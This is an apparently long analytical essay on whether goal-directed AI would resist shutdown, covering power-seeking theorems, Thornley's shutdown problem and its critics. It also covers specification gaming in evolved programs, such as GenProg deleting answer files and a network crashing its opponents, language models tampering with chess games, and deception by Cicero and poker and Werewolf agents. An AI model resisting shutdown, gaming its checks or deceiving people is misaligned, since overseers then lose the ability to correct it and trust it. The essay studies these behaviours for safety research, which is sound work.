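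"Corrigibility" left the problem open in 2015, suggesting that a different way of handling the conditional expectation might prevent the trick with the coin. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports that later workshops with mathematicians produced no really good idea. It also concedes that real AI systems don't have utility functions that programmers can set at will, and compares the exercise to a physics problem about a perfect sphere on a frictionless slope. The failures therefore concern a certain kind of idealised agent, but they do show that making a system indifferent to its off switch is different from making it want the switch to work.

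### Broersen's objection

Jan Broersen, a logician at Utrecht University, rejects the step from chess programs to robots in the 2018 blog post from Responsible Intelligent Systems. He doubts that programs have goals at all, but accepts the word as a useful way of talking. His main point is that people define a chess program's goal relative to a search space, the game of chess, and that the goal has no use or meaning outside it. More computing power would let the program search that space better, but he says it could not, by definition, make the program look for ways of winning beyond the board, because the goal doesn't apply to them.

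Broersen anticipates the reply that somebody could widen the search space, and says this begs the question. If people give a chess program tactics from outside chess, of course it may find the ones Omohundro worries about. He imagines teaching chess to a military drone that can already identify and kill combatants, and writes that nobody should complain or be surprised if it later kills its opponent. He also doubts that anyone could construct a fully general search space, which would have to be infinite in many dimensions, including concepts, time and experiences.

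He is right about chess programs. They lack the action and the model, and more computing power supplies neither. Anyone who fears that Stockfish will turn on its operators once it has enough processors should drop the idea, and so should anyone who thinks that skill at chess alone could produce the chess robot. (Programs do sometimes exploit effects their designers overlooked, but those effects were within reach of their actions all along.)

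The charge of begging the question is less successful. Omohundro gives his robot a wide set of actions from the start and argues about what it would do with them. The charge would hold if he had tried to derive that set from the robot's skill at chess. Broersen accepts Omohundro's reasoning to this extent, since he expects his own drone to find the lethal tactic. They agree about what follows from a wide search space, so their remaining disagreement is mostly about whether anyone would build a goal-seeking machine that has one.

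Developers now do this on purpose, because a system that can act is more useful than one that can only answer. Thornley lists robot limbs, web browsing, text channels to people, the use of outside services and the ability to run code among the things that AI companies have given their systems. A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools, such as typed commands, to carry out a task over many steps. It doesn't have a search space in Broersen's sense. Its designers fix the symbols it can produce but don't list what every command written in those symbols will do to a computer, so nobody had to construct the infinite space that Broersen thought unmanageable.

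This reply shows that the action is available. It also makes the model more plausible, because the text used to train language models often describes computers, switches and the people who use them. But it does not show that a shutdown scores badly by the system's objective, or that the system has an objective in the way a chess program does. Those claims need a separate argument, and their defenders usually argue from goals in general.

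### How many goals favour staying on?

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it continues to exist. It therefore has a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself. He limits this to "a fairly wide range of conditions". Software that can copy itself, for example, may have little reason to preserve any one copy, as long as some copy keeps the same goal.

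A small model gives a rough idea of how often a goal might favour staying on. Suppose an agent gets one outcome if it is switched off and can choose among three others if it stays on. We don't know its goal, so we draw a value for each outcome independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to have the highest value, so the agent must stay on to get the best one three times in four. If staying on offered 99 outcomes instead of three, this would be true 99 times in 100.

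*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves theorems that extend this reasoning. In its framework, an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward in each state. A reward function sets the reward for each state, and an optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time.

Their results do not require independent draws. Any four different values, say 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of these the largest value lands on the staying-on side. When Turner and his co-authors write "most reward functions", they are counting in this way, over all the ways of reassigning a given set of rewards to the states.

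The proofs rely on symmetry. Suppose the futures open to an agent if it stays on include a relabelled copy of those open to it if it shuts down. Swapping the rewards between the original and the copy turns any reward function that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on. The versions that favour shutdown can therefore never outnumber those that favour staying on, and if staying on also offers futures beyond the copy, the majority favouring it can be larger.

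"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" measures the power of a state by how much reward an optimal agent could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay for good or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. Staying switched on gives the agent more options, so it usually gives the agent more power in this sense.

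The result on shutdown concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, so only where they end up matters. Shutdown is a state with no exit, which makes it just one of the available endings, and for most reward functions some other ending is better. The paper illustrates this with Pac-Man, in a position where going left would run the player into a ghost. Most possible reward functions over the game's states look nothing like its real score, yet most of them still make it better to stay alive.

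Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them "if physically possible". They note that their proofs cover only optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function rather than an arbitrary one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, extends the theory to learned policies. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a further step by Krakovna and Kramar, who argued in 2023 that an agent with a goal learned in training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation, assuming its goal could be any that fits the training. But it also notes Turner's argument that reward is not what trained policies optimise. If he is right, we can't infer a trained system's behaviour directly from a theorem about optimal policies.

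### Thorstad and Gallow

David Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) raises five challenges to using these theorems to argue that AI will permanently disempower humanity. One is that resisting shutdown falls far short of taking over the world. An agent may find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. In the inequality, $c$ may be much higher for an agent with other values than for one that cares only about winning.

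Thorstad also objects to counting reward functions as if designers exercised no judgement. Suppose a person can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of reassigning moral values to these options rank one of the three bad ones highest, but that is no reason to expect a person with ordinary morals to harm her. Counting the goals a system could have had tells us little about the goal it actually has.

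Thorstad's sharpest example is Dreamland, which replaces the single off state with a large set of harmless states, such as ways of counting sheep. The agent can move between these states but never leave them. If there are nine of these states and three outcomes of staying awake, then in the small model above the best of the twelve outcomes lies in Dreamland three times in four, so most agents would go to sleep. Defenders of the theorems might answer that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. Thorstad replies that what matters then is how agents value states, not how many states there are. If the defenders accept the result instead, they have admitted that there is an easy way to make most agents harmless.

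This seriously weakens the idea that counting alone can show what an unknown agent will do, since the answer depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. It weakens the case of the chess robot much less, because a machine whose goal is to win future games loses by being shut down, however the outcomes are counted. The same is true of most work that people would want a machine to keep doing. Renaming the off state "Dreamland" and filling it with sheep would not help the robot win any more games, so it would still have a reason to stay on. The direct calculation is therefore better evidence than the count for systems with a known, open-ended task, but it doesn't support the claim about "almost any goal", since a machine whose objective covers only the current game has nothing to gain from staying on after the last move.

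J. Dmitri Gallow tested a similar claim with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence*. According to Thorstad's summary, if one assumes little about how people design AI systems, only a few tendencies emerge across goals: preserving options, preserving the agent's current goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. The first tendency fits with the results on shutdown, because a switched-off machine has no options. It fits less well with seizing power over people. Gallow argues that disempowering humans might even close off options, because the agent would have fewer other agents to interact with. The tendency to keep an option open may also be weak, so a modest disadvantage could outweigh it.

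### Which agents resist

Thornley asks what features make an agent interfere with its off switch, and whether a useful agent could do without them, rather than how many goals favour staying on. He defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His theorems do not require the agent to maximise expected utility, so they cover more kinds of agent than the theorems in *Corrigibility* do.

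Thornley begins with an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, where trying has no downside in itself. The agent thinks at least one step ahead, has no circular preferences, prefers a higher chance of a result it likes, and doesn't object to tampering as such. Thornley proves that if this agent prefers the prospect of staying on, it will reliably try to prevent the press, and if it prefers the prospect of shutting down, it will reliably try to cause it. This is the inequality with $c$ set to zero, without the assumption that the agent assigns a number to every outcome.

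An agent with no preference either way would escape this result, but such an agent is hard to make useful. Thornley gives the example of an agent whose job is to discover facts. Whether its life is short or long, it prefers discovering five facts to four, four to three, and so on down to none. That gives six possible short lives and six possible long ones, or 36 pairs with one of each. Suppose the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two prospects it either prefers one or values them exactly equally. If it values three facts in a short life exactly as much as four in a long life, it must prefer five in a long life to three in a short one. Each short life can therefore tie with at most one long life, so in at least 30 of the 36 pairs the agent prefers one life to the other. In many situations it will then have a reason to influence the button.

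Tampering with the button takes time away from an agent's job, but a patient agent may still do it, because it is willing to accept less now in return for more later. Thornley proves that an agent with complete preferences and even a little patience will in some cases give up part of its goal early on to prevent or cause a later press of the button, and that a more patient agent will give up more. An agent with no patience would be of little use, because it would look only as far as its next action. So the patience that makes an agent good at long tasks also makes it willing to give up more to influence its off switch, just as a longer run of future games did for the chess player.

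None of this shows that trained systems have such preferences. The theorems are most useful as a guide to possible solutions, since an agent that never tampers with its shutdown button must violate at least one of their conditions. Training an agent to dislike tampering would violate one, but Thornley doubts that developers could be confident that the dislike was strong and general enough to hold in every likely situation.

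Thornley has chosen to explore the completeness condition. Someone who can't choose between a career in law and one in music may still be undecided after the law firm adds a hundred pounds to its offer, which shows that the two careers were not exactly equal in value. An agent's preferences could have the same kind of gap between short lives and long ones. It would prefer more facts to fewer in lives of the same length, but have no preference between lives of different lengths, even after a small improvement to one of them. For this agent, $p-u$ would not be positive, negative or zero, because no number would represent the difference. Thornley does not present this as a finished solution. On a first look through the conditions, he found none that a useful agent could clearly do without and whose absence would clearly make the agent safe to switch off.

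## Winning by means outside the rules

A move in a computer game also affects the computer. It takes up memory and processor time, and when two programs play each other, the opponent's program has to read it. Stockfish's search doesn't represent these effects. But a program can come to exploit such an effect even if nobody represented it anywhere, provided the process that produced the program rewarded wins regardless of how they came about.

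### A very distant square

The clearest example is a tic-tac-toe player described in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), a collection of 32 anecdotes from researchers who breed computer programs much as farmers breed animals. The researchers score every program in a population with a rule called a fitness function, copy the high scorers with random changes, and repeat this for many generations.

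Risto Miikkulainen's 1997 graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin ended in a tic-tac-toe tournament. Players needed five in a row, and the board had no edges. Most students submitted programs that searched ahead. One entry was an evolved neural network that took the board as input and output its chosen square.

Because a network can't have a separate output for every square of an endless board, this one gave coordinates, using an exponential function to cover a very wide range. If that function is $e^x$, then an $x$ of 3 gives a coordinate of about 20, and an $x$ of 14 gives one of about 1.2 million. A modest change inside the network can therefore place its mark extremely far from the rest of the game.

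Networks that opened with such a move won many games. The opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match. If an opponent stored the board as a full grid with one byte per square, a grid 8,192 squares wide would take 64 megabytes, a lot for a computer in 1997, and one 1.2 million squares wide would take about 1.4 terabytes. An opponent that stored only the occupied squares would have needed just a few extra bytes, and the distant move would have given it a free turn.

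The distant square was almost worthless as a tic-tac-toe move, since it neither blocked a line nor helped to build one near the other marks. It was valuable only because of its effect on the opponent's memory. The chess machine that Russell and Norvig imagine would hypnotise or blackmail its opponent because it can predict how that would affect the result. The network in Austin, however, received only the board as input, so it disabled its opponents without any information about memory or about opponents being programs that can crash.

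### Deleting the answers

Other stories in the collection involve GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving them. A user writes a set of tests, and candidate programs that pass more of the tests leave more offspring.

In one experiment, the fitness function compared each candidate program's output with the correct output, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although their code was clearly still broken. One candidate had deleted the text files when it ran, and without them the fitness function gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others.

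A single random change produced a program that deleted files. Selection did not build up this trick gradually, because the deletion raised every candidate's score and so gave the program responsible no advantage. Once all the candidates scored the same, selection could not favour any of them, and the experiment could no longer find repairs.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because the tests did not count an empty list as out of order. In another project, the fitness function limited how much processor time a candidate could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

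These are all examples of specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. A program that deletes the answers gets a perfect score without repairing anything, so the score is wrong. The tic-tac-toe player also fits the definition, but its score was correct, because it won its matches under a tournament rule that treated a crash as a forfeit. Lehman and colleagues therefore put the GenProg stories under "misspecified fitness functions" and the tournament under "unintended debugging", their name for cases where evolved programs expose unknown bugs.

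### Why selection finds these routes

A planning program such as Stockfish chooses by prediction. Let $\hat W(a)$ be the outcome that its world model predicts for an action $a$, and let $V$ be the score of an outcome. The planner takes the action

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\,V(\hat W(a)).$$

An effect that is missing from $\hat W$ can't influence this choice, however large it is in reality. Selection, by contrast, runs each candidate program $\pi$ and favours those with the highest $V(W(\pi))$, where $W(\pi)$ is the actual outcome rather than a predicted one. That outcome depends on the computer's real memory, files and bugs, so any effect that raises the score counts in a program's favour, whether or not the program represents it.

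MENACE, Michie's matchbox machine, can illustrate this. Suppose its opponent concedes whenever MENACE opens in a corner. The first box starts with four beads for each of three kinds of opening, so MENACE initially opens in a corner one time in three. Each concession counts as a win and adds three corner beads. After ten concessions, 34 of the 42 beads are corner beads, and MENACE opens in a corner 81% of the time. This happens whether or not the operator has noticed the opponent's habit, and the boxes contain no information about it.

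Adrian Thompson evolved the wiring of a real reconfigurable chip so that it could tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations he had a circuit that did this perfectly. When he disabled the parts that had no wired connection to the main circuit, it performed worse. The circuit depended on some kind of electromagnetic coupling between unconnected parts, and also on the quirks of that particular chip and the temperature of the laboratory. An engineer working from a wiring diagram would never have used the coupling, because the diagram leaves it out.

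The "actual outcome" is whatever the scoring system records, and that system may itself be a simulation. Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that brakes aircraft smoothly as they land on a carrier, and almost immediately got suspiciously good results. The evolved controllers applied a force too large for the computer to store, so it was recorded as zero. The simulator therefore calculated no strain on the aircraft or the pilot, and gave a perfect score to controllers that would have been disastrous on a real carrier.

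This qualifies one of the four requirements for resisting shutdown, that a program have a world model connecting an action with its benefit. The requirement holds for programs that choose actions by predicting their results, but selection could produce resistance to shutdown in a program that has no world model.

A program can also find a way to do something after its direct means of doing it has been removed. Researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to find different ways for a robot arm to move a small box. In a follow-up experiment, they disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm to push the box around clumsily. Instead, the algorithm found ways of hitting the box that forced the gripper's fingers apart, so that the arm ended up holding it firmly. The arm no longer had a command to open the gripper, but its remaining commands could still have that effect.

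However, selection can favour a loophole only if some candidate finds it by chance and it improves that candidate's score. If the network in Austin had only been able to name squares near the centre, it could not have crashed its opponents. To evolve a chess player that protects its off switch, somebody would have to give the candidates a way to affect the switch, turn some of them off mid-game, and record those games as losses, none of which happens in ordinary chess training.

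The anecdotes are also poor evidence of how often such things happen, because Lehman and colleagues picked unusually striking ones from 90 submissions for a "greatest hits" collection. They do report that the most common surprise in the field is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select for and what they selected for. In most of the stories, somebody noticed the problem and fixed it with a small change, although it took several attempts to stop organisms from "playing dead" during a test.

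### A paused game of Tetris

Tom Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, describes software that plays games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s console. He presented it at a joke conference, but the software is real. It looked ahead and found its own odd way to avoid losing.

One of Murphy's programs analyses a short recording of him playing a game and picks out places in the console's 2,048 bytes of memory whose values tend to rise, such as those holding the score or the level number. A second program plays the game and treats increases in those values as progress. Murphy gave neither program the rules or the objective of any game.

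The player chooses its button presses by testing them in an emulator, software that reproduces the console's behaviour. It saves the state of the game and tries one possible sequence of presses for the next ten frames, about a sixth of a second of play. It then tries each of 40 longer continuations, some lasting 13 seconds, and compares the memory at the end with the memory at the start. After testing the other ten-frame sequences in the same way, it returns to the saved state and plays the one with the best prospects.

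In Tetris, the player fits falling pieces together into complete rows, which then disappear, and the game ends when the pile reaches the top. Murphy's software never completed a row. It placed the pieces worse than random play would have, perhaps because the game gives a few points for every piece that lands, which rewarded stacking them quickly. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, the software paused it and left it paused.

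The software built its play from the button presses in the recording. These included the start button, which pauses the game, only because players also need it to get through the opening menus. The software used pause again in Bubble Bobble, a game about dinosaurs that trap monsters in bubbles. On its last life, it paused for about a thousand frames until it found a promising continuation, then unpaused and killed three monsters. Murphy suggests that the software probably treated a paused game as modest progress because a few values in memory, such as the position in the music, kept rising.

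The Tetris player meets the four requirements from the previous section if the end of the game takes the place of the off switch. It had an action that delayed the end and a model that included the effect of that action. Its objective presumably scored a finished game below a paused one, and it lost very little by pausing. None of this required skill at Tetris. But the program had no reason to protect the computer it was running on, because the emulator reproduces the console and not Murphy's own machine, so no continuation it tried ended with someone closing the program.

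Stockfish also looks ahead, but it does so using the rules of chess as its programmers wrote them. Murphy's player looked ahead by running the game's own code, including its pause button and its bugs. In Super Mario Bros., for example, the game counts Mario as stomping on an enemy whenever he is moving downwards, even if the enemy is above him. The software used this to bounce off an enemy that was about to hit him from overhead, a jump that a planner working from the instruction booklet would have scored as fatal.

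### A thought experiment about memory

AlphaZero combines planning with learning from results, which raises the question of whether its training could lead it to exploit the computer. Participants in an online discussion of Omohundro's argument debated this as a thought experiment, and nobody claimed that any chess program had done it.

One participant objected that chess and Go programs had become superhuman without, for instance, killing other processes on the computer to free up resources, and that a theory that couldn't explain this was not much use. Someone answered that a chess tree search would never discover this tactic, though an evolved chess player might. A reply to that answer described how a program like AlphaZero could learn it.

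1. A search tree takes up more memory as it grows. Programmers normally set a limit, but one might forget to, or might limit the depth of the tree when it is the total number of positions that matters.
2. When a computer runs out of memory, the operating system usually kills a process to free some. It doesn't always choose the process that caused the shortage, so the chess program may survive while another program dies.
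3. The chess program can now build a bigger tree, which improves its play.
4. Over many games, training reinforces a habit of searching very widely at the start, until the operating system kills something, and then using the extra memory for the rest of the game.

In this story the chess program has no representation of the other processes and never deals with them directly. The person who proposed the story conceded that AlphaZero's network might be unable to detect the benefit, which could look like random noise in its evaluations. They thought a variant whose network directly controls the growth of the search tree was more likely to behave this way. The story also requires the program to learn. When someone asked whether Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would do the same if it ran for long enough, the answer was probably not, because it didn't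 seem to have learned from its games.

The original objector replied that the story depends entirely on details of the program and the operating system. A programmer who knew a general theorem about goal-directed agents would probably never think of those details, and one who did think of them could prevent the problem without the theorem by capping the program's memory.

The objector is right about AlphaZero. In training, it ran a fixed number of simulations per move, and each simulation added at most one new position to the tree, so spare memory would not have helped it. And since it trained against itself, any memory it freed would probably have helped its opponent just as much. The story would require a differently built program and a mistake by whoever built it.

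The story is still coherent, and it exposes a gap in Broersen's objection that a chess program cannot look for ways of winning outside its search space. The search in the story stays on the board, but the training rewards an effect beyond it. A memory cap would close this loophole, but someone would have to anticipate the memory problem first, and the students whose programs crashed in Austin did not.

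### Selection, planning and reasoning

The tic-tac-toe network and the GenProg programs exploited loopholes found through selection or chance, as did the program in the memory story. The Tetris player found its loophole by searching a model that happened to contain it. An agent might also find a loophole by reasoning. It could work out from general knowledge that its opponent is a program, that the program stores the state of the game somewhere on the computer, and that changing the stored state would change the result. It would need neither thousands of trial games nor an exact copy of the system to experiment on.

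Language models told to beat a strong chess engine have sometimes tampered with the game instead of playing it. They do this by reasoning from what they have learned about computers in general. Selection may still contribute indirectly, because training that rewarded shortcuts on other tasks, as in the reward hacking of current agents, could make a model more likely to look for one here.

These routes lead to different behaviour once somebody closes the loophole. If every opponent in the tournament had switched to storing only the occupied squares, the evolved network would have kept wasting its first move until further selection changed it. If Murphy had removed the pause function from the emulator, the Tetris player would have gained nothing from the button at its next decision and would have chosen among the remaining moves. A reasoning agent can look for another way to the same result,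 including one that nobody has tried. Fixing loopholes one at a time, which worked for most of the researchers in the collection, is therefore a much weaker defence against such an agent.

They also differ when there is an off switch that nobody has ever pressed. Selection can't favour protecting the switch, because it has never affected a score. A planner will protect it only if its model includes the switch and the other requirements hold. A reasoning agent could work out what the switch does from a description.

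## When concealment helps a player win

Step 3 of the argument is that the best way to achieve an objective will sometimes involve concealing one's plans. Tic-tac-toe and chess are poor models of this because a perfect player of either game could reveal its plans without doing any worse.

Suppose that in the tic-tac-toe position where X had to block at square 8, X gives O a list of its answers to every move O might make for the rest of the game. O can search the list for its best line, but minimax has already done that search. It gave square 8 a value of 0 because O can't get more than a draw, even if it knows all of X's answers in advance.

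A perfect chess player would gain nothing from secrecy either. Stockfish still makes mistakes, so someone with a copy of it could look for positions it misjudges and steer the game towards them. Secrecy would help Stockfish only by hiding these errors, and a better search would also help by reducing them.

### Feints and traps

MIRI credits Stockfish with long-term plans that include "brilliant feints". A feint is a move meant to mislead the opponent about what is coming, and a standard engine has no model of what the opponent expects. Minimax scores each move on the assumption that the opponent will make the most damaging reply. If Stockfish threatens something on one side of the board and then breaks through on the other, that is because its search found no reply that covers both. A human who defended the wrong side may feel tricked, and a commentator may call the first move a feint, but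 Stockfish would have given that move the same score if the opponent had been reading its analysis.

Calling the move a feint is therefore the onlooker's interpretation. This only slightly weakens MIRI's argument, because MIRI uses the phrase to illustrate foresight, which Stockfish does have. But the phrase is not evidence that chess engines already deceive anyone.

Traps, however, help against imperfect opponents. Suppose one move guarantees a draw, while another wins unless the opponent finds a single difficult reply, in which case it loses. Minimax scores the first move 0 and the second −1, and plays the first. Against a person who finds the reply three times in ten, the second move has an expected score of $0.7-0.3=0.4$. A program that takes its opponent's mistakes into account, like the engines that developers have trained to beat weaker humans after giving up a piece, would do better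 to set the trap. The trap exploits the opponent's poor calculation but conceals nothing, since everything the opponent needs to find the reply is on the board.

### Three-card poker

Concealment starts to help a player when it knows something its opponent doesn't. The mathematician Harold Kuhn completely solved a very small game of this kind in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950).

Two players each put one chip in the pot and draw one card from a pack containing a jack, a queen and a king. The first player either bets one more chip or passes. If the first player bets, the second can match the bet (call) or give up the pot (fold). If the first player passes, the second can pass too or bet, and after a bet the first player must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins the pot.

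Kuhn looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player could gain by switching to another. The second player has only one equilibrium strategy, but the first player has one for each value of a number $a$ between 0 and 1/3.

| Situation | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player, opening | Bet with probability $a$ | Pass | Bet with probability $3a$ |
| First player, after passing and facing a bet | Fold | Call with probability $a+1/3$ | Call |
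| Second player, after a pass | Bet with probability 1/3 | Pass | Bet |
| Second player, facing a bet | Fold | Call with probability 1/3 | Call |

Betting with the jack is a bluff, since it can win only if the opponent folds. The ratio of one bluff to three honest bets follows from the position of a second player who holds the queen and faces a bet. The pot contains three chips, and calling costs one. If the first player has the jack, calling gains three chips compared with folding, and if the first player has the king, it loses one. When a fraction $\beta$ of the bets are bluffs, the average gain from calling is

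$$3\beta-(1-\beta)=4\beta-1,$$

which is zero when one bet in four is a bluff. The first player is equally likely to hold the jack or the king. If it bets them with probabilities $a$ and $k$, then $\beta=a/(a+k)$, and this equals 1/4 exactly when $k=3a$. Since $k$ can't exceed 1, $a$ can't exceed 1/3.

If the first player bluffs less often than this, the second player can fold every queen, and the first player's bets with a king win nothing extra. If the first player bluffs more often, the second player can call with every queen. The second player's calling rate is calculated in a similar way. A first player who passes with a jack always loses the one-chip ante. One who bets with a jack loses two chips against a king. Against a queen, if the second player calls one time in three, the bet wins one chip two-thirds of the time and loses two chips one-third of the time, so it breaks even on average.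 Averaged over the two possible opposing cards, betting also loses one chip, so the first player gains nothing by bluffing more or less often.

With equilibrium play on both sides, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand because it has to act first. A first player who bets every king and never bets a jack will lose at least 1/9 against the best reply, twice as much, because its bets reveal its card. The first player can set $a$ to 0 and never bluff without increasing its losses, provided it also passes with every king. It then hides a good card instead of misrepresenting a bad one. The second player doesn't have this option and must bluff with a third of its jacks after a pass.

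Kuhn defines bluffing as "betting with a 1", where 1 is the lowest card. This definition refers only to a card and an action, not to intentions. The amount of bluffing depends on the stakes. If the bet is twice the ante, the first player never bluffs, and the second doesn't need to. A program that calculates this will bluff when bluffing helps it win, without any wish to deceive.

The program can announce its strategy in advance, including the value of $a$, because the equilibrium strategy does equally well against an opponent who knows it, as long as the opponent can't see the card. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where choosing each option with a probability of one third breaks even on average against anyone. A player can safely reveal those probabilities, but not the option it has just picked. So even in poker,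 a perfect two-player program has to conceal only a fact about the current hand, and its general policy can be public.

### Pluribus

Brown and Sandholm's program, Pluribus, was the first to beat top professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It learned by playing against copies of itself, starting with random play. After each simulated hand, the training algorithm goes back over one player's decisions and calculates how much better or worse every other available action would have done. It adds the difference to a running total for that action, called its counterfactual regret, and then makes actions with higher totals more likely. If betting a weak hand would have made the other players fold, the total for betting that hand goes up. If the program starts doing this too often, its copies learn to call and the total comes down.

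The search used in chess doesn't work in poker, because the value of a bet depends on how often the player makes it with other hands. Facebook AI (2019), which developed Pluribus with Carnegie Mellon University, explains that the program calculates how likely it would have been to reach the current situation with each hand it might hold. It works out how it would act with every one of those hands and balances the actions so that they reveal little, before playing the hand it actually has. Unlike Stockfish, Pluribus therefore represents what an observer who knew its strategy could infer from its behaviour.

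In one test, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, each of whom had won more than a million dollars. It won about 5 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is a forced bet of fixed size), after a statistical correction for lucky cards. In another test, three professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and together lost 2.3 big blinds per 100 hands. Pluribus never adapted to its opponents, so they had thousands of hands to study a fixed strategy. No theorem guarantees that such a strategy is safe with six players, but the professionals did not find a way to beat it.

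In Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table*, Brown said that the program "knows" its opponents would fold if it only bet good hands. The regret totals contain no such statement, though this is a natural way to describe the program. *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025) compared a program trained by regret with one trained by ordinary trial and error, in a small poker game. Both bluffed, but the trial-and-error program bluffed more cautiously and succeeded more often. The two did about equally well overall.

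### Cicero

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private, write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once, and the rules don't require them to keep promises. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning program and finished in the top 10% of players in a tournament against humans.

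Meta described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful". Peter Park, who examined Meta's published game data, told Courthouse News that he and his colleagues had found many cases of Cicero "systematically deceiving" human players. *We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay on LessWrong, goes through their examples. In one, which Park and his colleagues call "premeditated deception", they say Cicero made a commitment it never intended to keep. In another, Cicero explained a spell offline with a story about a girlfriend.

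In a public question session, Cicero's developers, posting as MetaAI_Official, wrote that Cicero plans moves for itself and for other players and tries to base its messages on those plans. They said it might later "change its mind" but did not intentionally lie. They added that the best human players rarely lie either, because lying destroys trust.

Both sides accept that Cicero's moves sometimes contradicted its messages. They disagree about what its plan was when it sent them. A program that recalculates its plan every turn can break many promises even if each one matched its plan when it was sent. The human ally loses territory whether or not the promise matched the plan, and the messages and moves alone aren't enough to tell whether it did. The girlfriend story is simpler, since it was false when Cicero sent it. It looks more like a language model imitating human players' excuses than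 part of a plan to win, though it may have helped by making Cicero seem human.

A strong player can have little reason to lie even in a game that permits it. Deception was a small part of Cicero's success at Diplomacy. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) reports a study in which Cicero was less deceptive and less persuasive than its human opponents, who lied to it more once they realised it was an AI. According to Jonathan May, one of the researchers, Cicero played well because it had learned which moves to make from many games of Diplomacy.

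### Language models that play bluffing games

Small language models play Kuhn's game badly, even though the human writing they learn from contains plenty of advice about bluffing. In every language tested in *Skill Issue* (2026), Google's Gemma bet the king at least 92% of the time and bluffed with the jack at most 2.4% of the time. An equilibrium player who bet the king that often would bluff with the jack about 31% of the time. Gemma also bet the queen between 42% and 63% of the time, which an equilibrium player never does. An opponent who noticed how rarely Gemma bluffed could safely fold more often.

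*Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) explains that because published poker advice deals with one hand at a time, a model can give a sensible-sounding reason for betting a particular hand and still bluff too often or too rarely overall. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that training a model to imitate good play and then rewarding its individual decisions improved the style of its reasoning but did not make its play accurate. They got the best results by letting the model use outside tools.

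Larger models do better, though unevenly. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), ten leading models from early 2026 played 900,000 hands of two-player poker. Each pair played 20,000 hands, with every set of cards dealt twice and the seats swapped to reduce the effect of luck. GPT-5.2 won 47 big blinds per 100 hands, and GPT-5 mini lost 95. Gemini 3 Pro, which came first at chess, lost 15. When its opponent opened with a raise, Gemini 3 Pro folded 44% of the time and re-raised 6%, while GPT-5.2 folded 8% and re-raised 35%.

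Gemini 3 Pro came first when Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran about 31,500 games of Werewolf, a game that depends on deception. Two of the eight players are secretly werewolves. They eliminate someone each night, and each day the survivors debate and vote on whom to exile. Gemini 3 Pro did well both as a werewolf and as a villager.

In the game Werewolf, how much the werewolves gain from hiding depends on how safe it is for other players to tell the truth. When one model played all the roles under the standard rules, the villagers won 73% of games, because the Seer could reveal everything at once and the Doctor could protect the Seer every night. The rules had to be changed. Banning protection on consecutive nights, along with a few other changes, reduced the villagers' share of wins to 57%.

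It is harder to measure how much these models lie. *WOLF* (2025), another Werewolf test, asks each player to label which of its own statements are deceptive. Werewolves won 70 of 100 games and labelled 76% of their statements deceptive, but ordinary villagers labelled 71% of theirs the same way, often only because they had hedged or left something out. These labels are weak evidence of lying because they hardly distinguish the two roles. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) reports that players in that test judged one another's honesty correctly only about 52% of the time, and it criticises the use of self-reports as a standard of truth. It uses its own board game, which records the facts about what each player is hiding. Each player secretly chooses which piece is royal and can move that status to another piece during play. This is closer to hiding a plan than poker is, because the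 player decides what the secret is and can change it.

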